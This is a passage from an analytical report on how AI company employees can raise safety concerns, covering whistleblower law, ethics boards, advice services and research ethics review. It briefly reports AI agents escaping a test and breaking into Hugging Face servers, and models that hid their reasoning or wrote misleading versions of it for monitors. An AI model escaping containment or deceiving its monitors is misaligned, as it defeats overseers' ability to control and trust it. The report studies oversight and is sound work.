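These scores rate documents, so a company may have good auditors whom its framework never mentions, or describe a committee that rarely meets. Stelling and colleagues also scored whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. But outsiders cannot hold a company to an arrangement it has not described, and the wording of many frameworks makes it hard to hold companies to what they do describe. Most use phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and leave it unclear who makes the final decision. Several measure risk relative to competitors, which could let standards fall across the industry without any company breaking its own policy.

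Some of this has changed. Anthropic earned its 34% with an earlier policy, before it dropped the promise to pause in February 2026. OpenAI has adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases, and both companies have agreed to let outside assessors work inside the company. California's SB 53, one of the laws that now require frameworks, allows fines of up to $1 million each time a large developer violates its own framework, so a company that promises little has less risk of being fined. Stelling and colleagues warn that the law leaves unclear what counts as a violation.

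### Raising a concern inside the company

Suppose an engineer finds a serious safety flaw, but the head of the project wants to release the model anyway and threatens to fire anyone who objects. Schuett and colleagues suggest that the engineer could go to the ethics board. The board could advise the engineer on getting legal help and pass the case to the directors, who can overrule the head of the project. It could also discuss confidential details more easily than an outsider, because it belongs to the company or has a contract with it. This works only if employees know about the channel and trust it, and if somebody on the board understands whistleblowing. They warn that a badly run channel could make matters worse.

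That trust can quickly come under strain, as it did at OpenAI. On 9 October 2026 the company confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that the company accused them of a "breach of trust" and of violating its policies on sensitive information. OpenAI denied that the firings had anything to do with safety concerns or speaking out.

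The researchers gave their side in a letter to three of OpenAI's safety oversight groups. In July some of OpenAI's AI agents had escaped from a test and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the nonprofit evaluator that investigated the incident, and he said that OpenAI had fired him over how he communicated with METR. Balesni was working on an agreement between companies to keep their models monitorable, meaning that people can check a model's reasoning by reading the steps it writes out. Korbak, Wang and Balesni write in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that Balesni had the support of senior managers and removed sensitive details before sharing anything. Wang had accidentally opened a sensitive email through her access to an executive's account. She had already asked IT to remove that access, and she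 reported opening the email within minutes.

OpenAI has a legitimate interest in protecting secrets, and it has not given enough detail for outsiders to judge who is right. But the researchers' main worry does not depend on who is right. They said that colleagues no longer knew which conversations with outsiders could get them fired, and they asked OpenAI to write down clear rules. Two of the three had jobs that required them to talk to other organisations, yet their employer alone decided which conversations were acceptable. This matters particularly for systemic risk because companies cannot reach an agreement with each other without such conversations.

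### Reporting to an authority

An employee who cannot get a concern addressed inside the company can take it to the government. It then matters whether the law protects this employee and whether it covers a danger when no rule has been broken.

California's SB 53 forbids developers of frontier models to retaliate against certain employees who tell the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a superior about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe the danger exists but does not have to identify a broken law, so the protection covers some lawful dangers. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

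However, these protections apply only to employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on a product team who finds the same danger would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mainly covers reports of lawbreaking. A "catastrophic" risk is one that could, in a single incident, kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. It must also take one of a few listed forms, such as help with making biological weapons or a model that evades its developer's control.

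US federal law protects employees who make particular kinds of report. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, for example, protects employees of listed companies who report fraud against shareholders. It now protects staff at Anthropic, which went public in 2026, if they report that the company has misled investors about safety. It does not protect them if they report a danger that the company has described honestly but carries on with anyway. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 to fill this gap. The bill would protect employees who report a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if no law has been broken.

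The EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive protects people who report breaches of EU law in certain areas, and the AI Act extends this protection to people who report breaches of the Act. The directive counts conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule as a breach, but it does not cover dangers that break no rule. This gap may be small in practice for the largest models, because the AI Act requires their providers to assess and reduce systemic risks, as the Act defines them. A provider that ignores a serious danger may therefore already be breaking the law.

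None of these laws deals well with harm that arises from several companies' combined decisions. An employee of the hiring-software vendor might notice that its customers keep rejecting the same people. No single incident has injured anyone, the vendor does not build frontier models, and each customer's rejection rate looks normal. The employee could describe the pattern precisely and still be unable to name a rule that anyone had broken.

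### Going public and resigning

Going to the press carries more legal risk. SB 53's protection does not cover disclosures to journalists. The EU directive protects public disclosure only under certain conditions, such as when the authorities have failed to act in time or the danger to the public is imminent.

Employees can reduce their personal risk by acting together, because a company would find it much harder to dismiss hundreds of people than one. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a public statement to the US government. *Converging Concerns, Diverging Approaches* (Pielemeier, 2026) reports that they asked the government to help "buy time to address emerging risks". According to Korbak and colleagues, 394 of them worked at OpenAI. The signatories said competition between companies and countries was hindering safety work, and they took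 the problem to an institution with authority over more than one company. But a short public statement cannot include the confidential details that would let a government check the danger for itself.

In September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of research there and at OpenAI, writing that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". He said that many people at OpenAI had not grasped the stakes, and that people at Anthropic had but were "locked in a race to get there first", believing that no competitor would behave as responsibly. Two current Anthropic employees then publicly supported parts of his account. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) contrasts this support with earlier resignations. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade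 above 10%. Samuel Marks, who leads another of its safety teams, wrote that more senior employees were more concerned.

Coxon's resignation got attention. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, and Senator Bernie Sanders said he would soon propose a law to pause AI development (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*). In the following days, the heads of frontier AI companies called for a slowdown (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*). It is hard to say how much of this was due to Coxon, since the Hugging Face break-in and the July statement had already raised the alarm. Resigning also ended his access. Someone who resigns can describe what they saw but cannot check whether the company has since improved, and each such departure leaves fewer worried people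 inside.

Two months later the worry had spread, or at least more people were willing to talk about it. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, written for the news site Axios, Mills (2026) cited more than two dozen sources who said many employees at the two companies no longer believed their most powerful internal models could be released safely. In tests, the models had been difficult, perhaps impossible, to contain. Some models hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Some employees thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted to stop training new models. Several feared that executives would put profit first.

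Anonymous sources cannot show how common these views are, and worried people are more likely to call a reporter. But neither company denied the central claim in its published answer. OpenAI pointed to its new safety requirements. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe", that it might slow down or hold back even at a cost, and that it had delayed training a recent model to improve security.

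Anthropic's point makes employees more important. If a company reserves its strongest models for its own use, customers and independent researchers cannot discover the models' dangers. Only the company's staff, and any outside assessors it admits, will be able to report them.

### What insiders cannot see

Employees know their own company, but the case for continuing to build AI often depends on what other companies are doing. By Coxon's account, Anthropic keeps building because of what its staff believe about competitors. An ethics board there could read every internal document without learning whether that belief is true. Coxon had, unusually, worked at two of the companies, but he could not have known what OpenAI had decided since he left. Mills could compare the two companies because people at both talked to her, and neither company's internal channels can arrange that.

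Schuett and colleagues mention that an external board could in principle serve several companies at once, and that a central organisation could oversee the ethics boards of many companies. The Oversight Board has taken steps towards serving several companies. It tested ten AI models from Meta, OpenAI, Google and others for a July 2026 report on free expression, but it could only type prompts into them, as any customer can. To examine another company from the inside, it would need that company's invitation and probably Meta's agreement. AInauten's *Meta isn't setting its Oversight Board free just yet* relays an Engadget report that Meta had so far declined to move forward, even though some AI companies had privately signalled interest. None had done so publicly by July, according to Engadget's *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression*.

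## Advice services that practitioners can consult

An adviser independent of any one AI company could hear from people at several. The best-documented advice services are in American medical research, where scientists can take ethical questions to a research ethics consultation service and get non-binding advice. Most of these services belong to one university or hospital. They exist alongside institutional review boards (IRBs), which must approve almost all research on human subjects in the United States and mainly check whether studies comply with regulations and the law. Ipaktchian (2012) notes that IRBs have no authority over some kinds of research, including research that carries "broad social risk", and that consultation can help fill the gap.

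### A dispute over a survey in Iraq

Amy Hagopian, a global health researcher at the University of Washington, wanted to find out how many people had died because of the Iraq War, which began in 2003. Her institutional review board (IRB) required the consent forms to include the university's name. Her colleagues in Iraq refused to carry such forms because they feared a link to an American institution would get them killed. The IRB insisted that the name was an important part of informed consent, which is meant to protect study participants, not researchers.

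Hagopian took the dispute to Benjamin Wilfond, a bioethicist who ran a consultation service in Seattle. Scientific American's *Does Your Average Scientist Need an Ethicist on Call?* (2014) recounts his advice. Wilfond thought it would be ethical to leave the name off because participants would also be in danger if they signed a document linking them to an American university, the study otherwise posed little risk to them, and it would not happen unless the name came off. The IRB eventually agreed, and Hagopian's team estimated that nearly half a million people had died between 2003 and 2011 from causes attributable to the war.

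Wilfond had no power over the IRB. His advice probably worked because his first reason answered the board's objection by the board's own standard, since the name endangered the people the form was supposed to protect.

Stanford University runs a similar service. Anyone can email a request, including companies and research participants, and Stanford Medicine promises a reply within one business day. Staff refer questions to an IRB or a regulator when that body should handle them. An older flowchart, Stanford Medicine's *Benchside Ethics Consultation Service (BECS) Consultation Procedure*, shows how staff handled the rest. Whoever took the request answered it immediately if possible, called a team meeting if not, and brought in specialists if the team lacked the knowledge.

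Today at least one faculty member and one postdoctoral fellow meet the person or group for an hour. Within about two weeks they send a written report that covers the problems discussed and gives their recommendations. The service is free and confidential, and the client may not present the advice as Stanford's approval of the project. If the client agrees, the ethicists can publish an anonymised account of the case.

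Publication is the most important step for systemic risk because it can turn one client's question into guidance for a whole field. In 2011 a start-up asked Stanford how to sell a prenatal test that analyses fetal DNA in the mother's blood. The consultation led to a paper that called for changes to consent procedures and limits on selling such tests directly to consumers. Ethicists from several institutions have also pooled their records. *The Emergence of Clinical Research Ethics Consultation* draws on a shared collection of more than 350 consultations and 18 difficult cases that the group published with commentaries.

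### How often scientists ask

The National Institutes of Health (NIH) opened a research ethics consultation service at its research hospital, the Clinical Center, in 1996. Scientific American calls it the first of its kind, but *Current landscape of research ethics consultation services* (Taylor, Porter and colleagues, 2022) dates the earliest services to the late 1980s and early 1990s. Most growth came after 2006, when the NIH launched a large programme of grants to medical research centres. By 2010 more than 30 institutions had a service, but fewer than half of these had received a request in the previous year, and only six had received more than ten. Many grant applicants had proposed a service to show that they took ethics seriously, so some services may have opened before anyone wanted to use them.

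Taylor and colleagues repeated the survey in 2021 and got answers from 43 services. Only four had gone a year without a consultation, but almost two-thirds had handled fewer than ten. The number of consultations per service showed no statistically significant change from the 2010 survey. The comparison is rough because that survey covered only institutions with the NIH grants.

Some services handle more consultations. Tokushima University Hospital in Japan handled 125 in five years, according to Yanagawa, Katashima and colleagues (2018) in *Research ethics consultation*. Most were about whether a study complied with guidelines and regulations, which suggests that a busy service can still receive few questions about wider harms.

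The numbers are low partly because many scientists do not think they have ethical questions. McCormick, Boyce and Cho surveyed 856 researchers at seven American universities for *Biomedical Scientists' Perceptions of Ethical and Social Implications* (2009). Of these, 41% said their research had never raised an ethical or societal question. About half thought a consultation service would be at least moderately useful to researchers at their institution, but only 36% thought it would be useful to them personally.

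Fear also keeps people away. One postdoctoral researcher told McCormick and colleagues that asking for a consultation could "get [me] into trouble with my boss". Many other scientists have never heard of the services. Directors were still complaining about this when Miner, McCormick and Taylor interviewed 22 consultants at 20 institutions for *Who Are You Going to Call?* (2025).

A service that is rarely used can still be useful, since one good answer can be worth a lot and researchers may learn from earlier consultations. But there is little evidence on what the advice achieves. Cho, Tobin and colleagues, who ran a pilot at Stanford, report that consultations led to changes in study designs, consent forms and institutional policies. In the 2021 survey, only two services tracked what happened after a consultation. They counted IRB approvals and grants, which are measures of the researcher's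 success, not of whether anybody was safer.

### The cases nobody brings

Norman Fost, who studies research ethics at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, objects that an optional service will miss problems. "It's the cases they're not getting called about that worry me," he told Scientific American. He would rather put ethics panels inside the IRB system, which every study has to pass through, and have them look for problems that nobody else has noticed.

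Supporters of ethics consultation say it is meant to complement formal review. Steven Miles, a bioethicist at the University of Minnesota, argues that innovative research needs an independent person who can ask whether a study fulfils the spirit of publicly supported research, as well as whether the regulations permit it. A consultant can also help at any stage of a project, and a researcher may speak more openly to someone who has no power to stop the work.

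These are good reasons to offer the service, but they do not address Fost's worry about people who do not ask for advice. His own solution has a different gap, because even an IRB full of excellent ethicists could not act on social harms outside its authority.

Fost's objection is especially serious for systemic risk. Hagopian knew she had a problem because two groups were refusing to give way, but nobody at the five employers in the hiring example would have a reason to ask for advice. A service that waits for questions will hear about systemic risk mainly from people who happen to see more than their own part of the system.

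### Ethics as a service

Morley, Elhalal and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics as a service*, tried to work out how outside advice could help AI companies. By then there were more than 160 sets of AI ethics guidelines and many tools for putting them into practice. Morley and colleagues thought almost all the tools were either too flexible, so a company could choose whichever suited it, or too strict to allow for differences between products. They proposed dividing the work between the company and an independent board, an idea taken from cloud computing, where a customer can rent a ready-made platform and build its own software on it.

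The board would write an ethical code for the company after talking to the people its products might affect. It would also set out a procedure for applying the code and approve a list of tools. The company's employees would decide what each principle meant for their product, choose tools from the list and review the product when deciding what to build, while building it and after release. They would publish a record of who made each decision, when and why. The board would then audit the whole company. The board's members would not be employees but would have access to the company's source code, data and documents, under non-disclosure agreements if necessary.

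When the paper came out, Digital Catapult, a British organisation that works with start-ups, was trying out part of this scheme, including consultations with ethicists. Luciano Floridi, a co-author, chaired Digital Catapult's ethics board, and three other co-authors had worked for the organisation, so the trial was not fully independent. Morley and colleagues wrote that it remained to be seen whether the scheme would work in practice.

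The board both advises and audits, so an engineer may be reluctant to tell an adviser about a mistake, knowing that the adviser's colleagues will later inspect the company. The medical services avoid this by staying out of enforcement. The scheme also gives each company its own board, which would not know if a competitor had the same problem. Morley and colleagues accept that AI systems interact with one another and with society in ways their designers cannot predict. They propose re-evaluating each system regularly, but that still means looking at one system at a time.

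Other services have many clients. Northeastern University's *AI Ethics Advisory Board* offers organisations advice on demand from more than 40 experts in academia, industry and government. Gradient Institute's *Advisory & Guidance* describes confidential sessions in which senior leaders can question the non-profit's specialists. A small company that cannot afford its own ethics team could benefit from either. However, both services advise organisations or their leaders, so the developers described earlier, whose managers did not care that their hiring tool discriminated, would need those managers to ask for the advice.

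### Confidential advice for insiders

Nathan Labenz had no such service when he helped test GPT-4 for OpenAI. He thought the testing project was too small and that OpenAI's early safety measures did not work. He asked friends in AI safety for advice and then took his concerns to OpenAI's board, and the company dismissed him from the project. Labenz tells this story in *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution with Karl Koch, founder of the organisation of that name (AIWI). Labenz has since donated to AIWI.

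AIWI, a non-profit project hosted by the German association Whistleblower Netzwerk, surveyed employees of frontier AI companies. About half were not confident that they could tell whether something they had seen was a serious cause for concern, and more than 90% could not name any organisation that supports whistleblowers. These people may need advice well before they need a lawyer or a journalist. *Third Opinion Launches To Help AI Professionals Evaluate Concerning Developments* (OAISIS, 2024) announced Third Opinion, a service that AIWI set up for them under its earlier name, OAISIS. AIWI was still offering the service in July 2026.

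AIWI's *Third Opinion* describes how an employee can get advice from outside experts. The employee submits a question through Tor, a network that hides where a message comes from. The question must not contain confidential information or anything that would let a knowledgeable colleague guess who sent it. AIWI's staff help to reword it, often in an anonymous call, and then look for experts with no ties to the employee's company. The employee can suggest experts or refuse to have the question shown to people they do not know. Before seeing the question, the experts agree to keep it confidential. Their answers can take several weeks, after which the employee can send follow-up questions.

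AIWI does not push anyone to disclose anything. If the employee is still worried, AIWI can introduce them to a support organisation where legal privilege protects what they say. It deletes the conversation after 21 days of inactivity.

AIWI illustrates this with an invented employee called Tom, whose company does not publish the results of its model tests. His first question, whether his lab should publish them, reveals little about the company but is too vague to get a useful answer. With AIWI's help, he instead asks under what circumstances a lab should or should not publish its test results, and what leading labs have done before. Tom can then compare the experts' answers with what he knows about his company.

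This method suits questions about normal practice. It would work less well if Tom wanted to know what an odd test result meant, because the experts would need the details that the rules require him to leave out. They also cannot check his account, so if he has misunderstood what his company does, their answer may be correct for the situation he described and still mislead him.

*Safety consultations for AI lab employees* announced a simpler, experimental service for insiders, run by one person who tracks what AI companies do about safety. This person offered confidential calls to current and prospective employees of those companies, who could learn how their employer compared with its competitors.

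### Finding patterns across companies

Third Opinion accepts questions from individuals, and the American ethicists kept records from many institutions. An advice service for the whole AI field would have to do both. Schuett and colleagues mention an ethics board shared by several companies, but only as a suggestion. Morley and colleagues propose a more detailed scheme, but it covers one company at a time.

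The Gates Foundation set some precedent for a service that reaches beyond one institution by funding one to advise on research in different countries. According to *Sled dogs haul research into unmapped territory*, the service helped with a Chinese scientist's work on a mouse model of the human liver for testing vaccines. China did not have the same rules as the United States, so the service designed an oversight system for the project.

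To find systemic risks, a field-wide service would have to notice when people at different companies were asking about the same thing. Its success would depend on how often people ask. Suppose five companies have the same hidden fault, and each has an independent probability *q* that somebody there notices it and consults the service within a year. The chance that at least two of the companies ask that year is then 1 − (1 − *q*)^5 − 5*q*(1 − *q*)^4.

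| Chance that each company asks (*q*) | At least two ask | At least three ask |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% | 1% |
| 30% | 47% | 16% |
| 50% | 81% | 50% |

At the rates of use seen in medicine, the service would probably miss most shared faults. Real companies are not independent, which could help or hurt detection. A news story might prompt all five to ask in the same week, but a fault that is hard to see at one company is probably hard to see at the others too.

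The service would also have to recognise when two questions were about the same fault. Taylor and colleagues report that informed consent was by far the most common concern when ten American services pooled their data in 2012 and 2013. A service can use a category that broad to decide what to teach researchers, but not to detect that three employers had bought the same flawed software. To detect that, it would need to record the supplier, the model and the kind of failure.

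Those details are also the most likely to reveal who asked. The American services worried about confidentiality even though they dealt mostly with academic research, so they shared only a short statement of why each person had asked and some basic facts about the project. The risk is greater in AI because there are so few companies. A survey of the "frontier labs" that AIWI is running with Coventry University lists six. If only two of them use a certain training method, a published question about that method points to one of two companies, and perhaps to a team of ten people.

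The service could wait until at least three companies had raised a problem before publishing anything. This would protect the people who asked, but with *q* at 30% it would cut the chance of detecting a fault shared by five companies from 47% to 16%. The service could also keep detailed records and publish only general findings, but people would have to trust it with the details. Third Opinion avoids the need for this trust by asking employees only what type of organisation they work for and by deleting its records. It therefore could not reliably tell whether two questions came from the same company, or connect a question with one it had deleted a month before.

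The service could partly address Fost's point by asking questions as well as answering them. Each year it could send the same short questionnaire to staff at every company, asking, for instance, which outside software they rely on and which tests they have dropped for lack of time. AIWI's survey already asks frontier employees how they evaluate concerns and what stops them from speaking up. Only volunteers would respond, and they could not report what they had not seen. But the service could compare facts that seemed harmless to each person who supplied them.

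### Trade secrets

In medicine, the most frequent users of consultation services are principal investigators, the scientists in charge of a study, who can usually describe their own work to an adviser. But engineers at AI companies have usually signed agreements not to describe their company's work to outsiders.

These agreements have kept people quiet. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in shares when he left OpenAI and refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained that confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns".

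An advice service could protect confidential information by keeping it out of the questions, as Third Opinion does, but its advisers would then have less detail. It could also have lawyers take the questions, since legal privilege can cover confidential facts. But a lawyer works for the person who asks and could not add that person's facts to a shared record without permission. The service would also have to prevent competitors from using it to exchange commercially sensitive information, which competition law restricts.

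The companies could instead agree in advance to let their staff consult the service. This would allow the most useful conversations, and companies would benefit too, because an employee who gets a good answer may have no reason to go to the press. The agreement would have to say which topics employees could discuss and rule out punishment for discussing them. OpenAI's firing of the three researchers it accused of mishandling sensitive information shows why. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch et al., 2026) reports that one of them, Mikita Balesni, says the explanation he heard was that the company no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". Koch has an interest in the matter, since AIWI is one such organisation.

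A voluntary agreement would also attract mainly careful companies, which lose little by letting their staff talk to an adviser. Companies that are cutting corners on safety have good reason to refuse, so the service would know least about the companies that most needed advice, unless a law required all companies to take part.

### When an adviser should break confidence

Sometimes an adviser learns of a danger that others need to know about. Two psychologists studying a programme for young parents in Washington DC learned that a pregnant 15-year-old's partner was 24, which made him guilty of a crime under local law. They had promised the couple confidentiality, but the paediatrician Tomas Silber, who ran a consultation service, told them they had to report the crime. They explained this to the couple and went to the police, and the couple broke off contact.

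Silber could be certain because the law set the threshold for reporting. An adviser on AI would have to set its own and tell people about it before they sought advice. With a low threshold, the service could report more dangers, but fewer people would consult it. Suppose 100 employees with grave concerns would use a fully confidential service, and in 40 of these cases, the employee reports the danger or the company fixes it because of the advice. A service that had to report every grave danger would do better only if more than 40 of the 100 still came, even if every report worked, and nobody knows how many would.

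The threshold is harder to define for systemic risk, because a pattern spread across several companies may never produce the single incident that a law like SB 53 requires. The rule could instead require the service to describe a fault to a public authority once questions from three companies pointed to it, without naming the people or the companies. Most employees would probably accept this more readily than a rule that exposed their own case. But it would work only if the service could match the questions, and the authority would have to find the companies itself.

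AIWI promises never to act on a question without the employee's explicit consent. This makes it easier to trust, but it also means that Third Opinion would have to keep quiet if several people separately raised the same serious concern and none of them agreed to let it act. Despite this promise, a court could order AIWI to hand over conversations that it has not yet deleted.

### Who would give the advice, and who would pay

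Cho and colleagues found that consultants need to know how the science is done as well as how to reason about ethics. An AI service would need people who understand the newest models and, to advise on systemic risk, people who understand markets, supply chains and critical infrastructure. Almost half the American services had only one or two consultants in 2021, which would be too few to cover all these subjects.

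Wilfond's network is one way to share experts. When the head of a cystic fibrosis centre in Seattle was unsure whether to use the results of research tests in his patients' routine care, seven ethicists from the network joined the meeting by phone. They disagreed on some points, which reassured him because it suggested there was no single best answer. Third Opinion likewise recruits experts for each question rather than keeping a fixed panel.

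Many of the people who know most about the newest AI models work for the companies that build them and could not advise a competitor's employee. Independent experts often have to rely on what companies publish, so they may judge well whether a company is following normal practice but struggle to assess a danger that has appeared only in an unreleased model. Advice that takes several weeks may also arrive after the model in question has been released.

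Funding has been a problem even in medicine. In 2014 the NIH stopped funding the working group that supported the consultation services, and the directors Miner and colleagues interviewed still depended on grants and on the goodwill of their institutions' leaders. Wilfond's service charged drug companies $200 an hour. Similar fees would suit an AI company seeking advice, but an engineer seeking advice without the company's knowledge could hardly ask it to pay. A charity or a government could fund those cases.

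Labenz thinks supporting insiders is worth the expense even though he expects only a few dozen of them ever to seriously consider sounding an alarm. That is reasonable if the purpose is to help each of those people decide well. But a few dozen questions, spread over several years and six companies, would seldom include the repeated reports a service needs to spot a systemic risk.

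## Ethics review before a project is funded, run or published

Unlike consultation, ethics review is required before a project can go ahead, so it also reaches researchers who would never think of asking an ethicist. Institutions can insist on it because researchers depend on them. A university can forbid a study, a funder can withhold money, and a journal or conference can refuse to publish.

### What an institutional review board may consider

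Before a study on people begins, the researchers send their institutional review board (IRB) a plan explaining who will take part, what will happen to them, how they will give consent and who will see their data. The board can approve the plan, ask for changes or reject it. These boards, called research ethics committees in many other countries, have had these powers since the 1960s.

Under section 46.111 of title 45 of the US Code of Federal Regulations, a study must minimise risks to participants. The remaining risks must be reasonable compared with the benefits to participants and the importance of the knowledge the study may produce. But when the review board weighs the risks, it "should not consider possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research", such as effects on public policy.

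The board can therefore count new knowledge as a benefit but cannot count the harm that people may later do with it. Suppose volunteers play computer games so that researchers can build a model for screening job applicants. An IRB would check that the volunteers had consented and that their data was safe. Its remit would not include what might happen if 156 employers adopted the model and turned away the same people.

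Without this rule, a board could block a study of immigration or drug laws because its members disliked what politicians might do with the results. The rule also means boards don't have to forecast how a whole industry will use a finding, which people who are good at judging risks to participants may do poorly. But it leaves systemic risk outside the board's review, and most universities have not assigned anyone else to examine it.

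SACHRP, a committee that advises the US health department, recommends in *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm* that IRBs also try to reduce risks to living people whom a study endangers even though they are not its subjects. This would cover the interviewers in Hagopian's Iraq survey, who feared for their lives, but probably not a job applicant rejected years later by a product based on a study.

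Much AI research never reaches an ethics committee. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Looking before we leap* (2022) drew on published studies, eight interviews and workshops with 42 people from public and private research institutions. Ethics committees traditionally review only research on human subjects, and many guidelines exempt work that uses public or reused datasets, as much AI research does. Committee members are often unpaid volunteers without the time or training to judge AI projects. They usually review a project once, before it starts, although some harms appear only later.

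Committees have also approved AI research that later caused an outcry. The institute's examples include image-recognition systems that supposedly identify gay people or criminals, and a Google paper that contributed to the surveillance of Uighurs in China. The institute recommends that researchers write statements about the wider effects of their work, and that committees review high-risk projects more than once, for instance when the researchers collect data and again before they publish. Acting on such a statement would conflict with the rule on long-range effects that American IRBs follow, so a university that wants this kind of review needs a separate body.

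### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

Stanford University created such a body in 2020. Its Ethics and Society Review (ESR) examines risks to society that an IRB would have to ignore. The ESR gets its leverage from the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI), which funds AI research and does not release a grant until the researchers have completed the review. The process has four steps:

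1. The researchers write a statement about what could go wrong, who could suffer and what they will do about it. Stanford HAI's *2026 Seed Grants*, a call for proposals, asks for one page.
2. A panel from several disciplines reads the statement. It comments on the proposed safeguards, asks for missing details and adds risks that the researchers overlooked.
3. The researchers respond. They may change the design of the project, promise further safeguards or consult other people, and the panel can comment again.
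4. If no feasible safeguard seems good enough, the ESR explains to the researchers why it thinks the risks outweigh the benefits, and tells the funder.

The funder makes the final decision. In the 2026 call, which offered about 25 grants of up to $75,000, HAI listed the ESR's recommendations as one of its selection criteria.

One team wanted to build an algorithm that predicts whether new chemicals are toxic. After reading the examples on the ESR's form, the researchers realised that somebody could use the algorithm to design poisons. They promised to explain its proper uses and to monitor how people used it. The panel thought the tool would attract malicious users and so needed stronger safeguards. The researchers consulted federal policymakers, industry leaders and other scientists, decided that the existing guidance was inadequate, and went back to the ESR for help. The ESR then began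 work on a general framework for preventing the misuse of AI in biomedicine.

The ESR's founders evaluated its first year, in which it handled 41 proposals. In surveys and interviews, 58% of the researchers who had gone through the process felt it had influenced the design of their project, and all of them were willing to submit future projects. Researchers also asked for more help in thinking through ethical and social questions.

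This is a good result for a process that begins with a short statement, but it is weak evidence that the ESR prevents harm. The sample was small, the evaluators were assessing a process they had created, and they did not compare the projects with similar ones that had not been reviewed. Researchers who hoped for another grant also had some reason to answer favourably. The 58% may include projects whose designs hardly changed as well as ones that changed a great deal.

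By November 2024 the ESR had reviewed more than 160 proposals from over 250 researchers, for more than $67 million in funding. Stanford HAI (2024) gave these figures to the National Science Foundation (NSF), along with the risks that came up most often:

| Risk | Share of projects |
|---|---|
| Bias | 80% |
| Deliberate misuse | 61% |
| Making inequality worse | 60% |
| Loss of privacy | 45% |
| Errors by the model or tool | 34% |
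| Leaving affected communities out of the design | 26% |
| Mistakes by users | 23% |

None of these categories is specifically about many systems interacting, which is unsurprising because each panel assesses what a single project could do. A panel reviewing a hiring model would almost certainly ask whether it was biased against a particular group, but would be less likely to ask what would happen if most employers in a city bought it, because that depends on future sales.

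The ESR's staff already classify every proposal by subject, risks and safeguards, so they could also look for patterns across projects, such as a dozen teams building on the same model. If they found one, they could raise it with all the teams at once. But Stanford funds only a tiny part of AI research, and a national funder would see much more of it.

Large funders can make ethics review routine. The EU's Horizon 2020 programme applied it to every proposal in line for a grant, according to *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020*. Applicants filled in a checklist of ethical issues. At least two outside experts screened the proposals that needed a closer look, and those with the most serious or complicated issues got a fuller assessment.

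But many funders give applicants little reason to mention possible harm. The NSF, for instance, judges proposals partly on their "broader impacts", meaning benefits to society. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues, 2021) points out that such wording encourages applicants to describe only the good effects. The Stanford group has asked the NSF to add questions about harm and to recruit reviewers who can judge the answers. It thinks adding one or two people to an existing panel may take less time than setting up a separate process.

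### Review at AI conferences

AI researchers publish much of their work at conferences, whose reviewers see a project when it is nearly finished. In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest conferences, began requiring every paper to include a statement about its possible effects on society, good and bad. Reviewers could also refer a paper to ethics specialists. Prunkl and colleagues report that reviewers referred 13 papers that year, and that NeurIPS rejected four of them and accepted seven on conditions.

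*AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers, which averaged 169 words. About 10% of all papers and 25% of theory papers effectively opted out, some by writing only "Not applicable". Authors used words for positive effects more often than words for negative ones. Some statements were thoughtful, and the team stressed that this was the first year and that authors had received little guidance. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) notes that researchers doing theoretical work could state that they foresaw no consequences for society.

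This exemption is a problem for systemic risk because a general method can end up in thousands of products, and its inventors may be the people least able to predict how it will be used. *Societal AI Research Has Become Less Interdisciplinary* (Markus, Gilardi and Stetsenko, 2025) reviews earlier studies and notes that researchers on foundational projects often struggle to anticipate diffuse or indirect effects.

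In 2021, NeurIPS replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist on which authors indicate whether they have discussed potential harms. Answering "No" is generally not grounds for rejection, according to the form reprinted in *FormCoach* (2025), a paper that used it. The NeurIPS (2026) handbook for authors lists concerns such as safety, surveillance, discrimination and environmental damage, but does not require a separate section on them.

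Checklists can become a formality. *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* (Jinnath and Zhao, 2026) analysed 73,922 checklist answers from papers accepted at EMNLP 2025, a conference on language processing. In the main part of the conference, 53% of authors dismissed the potential risks of their work. Authors who answered "no" to a question were supposed to explain why, but 44.9% of the explanations were poor, and some were blank. About 6% of the checklists contained contradictions.

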